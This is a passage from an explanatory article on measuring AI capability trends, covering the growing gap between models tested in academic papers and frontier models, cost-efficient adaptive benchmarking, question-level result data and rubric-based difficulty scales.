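|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers covered | 68% | 64% | 55% |
| Median gap to the best model | 10.45 | 94.43 | 5.0 |
| Yearly growth of the gap | 4.07 | 28.84 | 6.92 |
| The same, across six date assumptions | 1.83 to 6.03 | 20.13 to 38.55 | 4.38 to 10.03 |
| Median gap to a stronger model of the same family | 12.63 | 111.89 | 0 |

The gap is positive and growing in all 18 combinations of index and date assumption, which is good evidence that academic papers are falling further behind. The size of the effect is much less certain. On the ECI alone, the growth of the gap varies more than threefold depending on the assumed dates. In the 746 papers that state their test dates and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap is 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure, although those papers may not be typical.

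The three measures use different units, but dividing the gap's yearly growth by its median size removes the units. The gap grows by 39% of its median size a year on the ECI, 31% on Chatbot Arena and 138% on the Artificial Analysis index. Some of the difference may arise because each measure covers a different set of papers.

The last row of the table is the most instructive. Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the models tested in papers fell short of stronger models available from the same family. They included only papers for which a stronger model existed according to the ECI, so the ECI gap had to be positive. Repeating the test with the Artificial Analysis index was a real check because that gap could be zero or negative, and the median was zero.

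The ECI figure also depends heavily on one pair of models. Of the 4,014 papers in this analysis, 2,588 compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, which qualify as a pair because their listed dates are exactly 90 days apart, the maximum allowed. Using OpenAI's own date for GPT-4, which is one day earlier, lowers the median from 12.63 to 8.54 points. Gringras and Salahshoor report all of this and say their checks are not a complete specification curve because they didn't try every combination of choices. ECI scores and Chatbot Arena ratings correlate at 0.93 across the 53 models that have both, so they are not independent checks.

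### Retest old models and keep the answers

Better data can fix problems that reanalysis can't, and the most direct way to improve the data is to run old and new models on the same questions under the same conditions. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* with 65 models and 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, so their data have none of the gaps that make it hard to link old models to new ones.

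Testing on that scale is expensive, and some questions cost far more than others. For GPT-4o, an average question about faulty tables costs 60 times as much as one about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore chose questions one at a time, using a model's earlier answers to find those that would reveal most about its abilities. After 16 questions, they could predict a new model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. When they also considered the price of each question, the model needed to process only 22,000 tokens (word fragments) to reach that accuracy, down from 141,000.

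On a single test with an α of 1, a seven-point error corresponds to about 0.3 capability units at a score of 50% and 0.8 at 90%. Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis because of their cost and extra settings, although recent claims of acceleration depend on those models. They also randomly selected the models whose scores they predicted instead of using the newest ones, so their predictions may be less accurate for a new kind of model.

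Publishing results for each question, instead of one total per benchmark, would help even without new tests. Researchers could then remove faulty questions or compare models only on questions that every model attempted. Ho and colleagues recommend question-level data because, with it, splitting a benchmark in two would no longer double its weight.

Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Data* describes a collection of 84 benchmarks, 69 of which already have full results for each question. One of them, the programming test LiveCodeBench, has 1,055 problems, but older models attempted only the first 713 or 880. Comparing every model on the 713 shared problems keeps the test fixed, though those problems may be too easy for the newest models. According to the chapter, changing the prompt format or scoring rule can also change the results on the same questions, and an agent's score depends partly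 on the software around the model. Question-level data are therefore comparable only if testers record how they ran each model.

### Rate difficulty without using model scores

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates the difficulty of each question with written rubrics, whereas the ECI infers difficulty from model scores. The 18 scales cover abilities (such as logical reasoning), areas of knowledge, and other sources of difficulty (such as how unusual a question is). Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with a description and three example questions for every level. A question about where someone with a false belief will look for a marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

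A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions, producing 289,944 ratings that agreed well with people's. For each scale, the researchers plotted how a model's success rate falls as the demand rises, and estimated its ability from that curve. The estimate doesn't depend on which other models took the test, so adding GPT-5 to the data could not change the estimate for GPT-3. The ratings also predicted success on individual questions better than the other methods they tried, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

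Separate scales could also show what kind of progress is raising an index. Among the 15 models in the study, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models that reason at length did better at logic, mathematics and understanding other minds.

The rubrics also have weaknesses. A question that people rate as demanding may be easy for a model, and ratings could shift if a different language model applied the rubrics. The gain from level 2 to level 3 isn't necessarily equal to the gain from level 4 to level 5. Combining the 18 abilities into one growth rate also requires deciding how much each should count. The scales have no upper limit in principle, but the first version puts everything from level 5 upwards in one category. A model that answers all the hardest questions will still saturate the collection.
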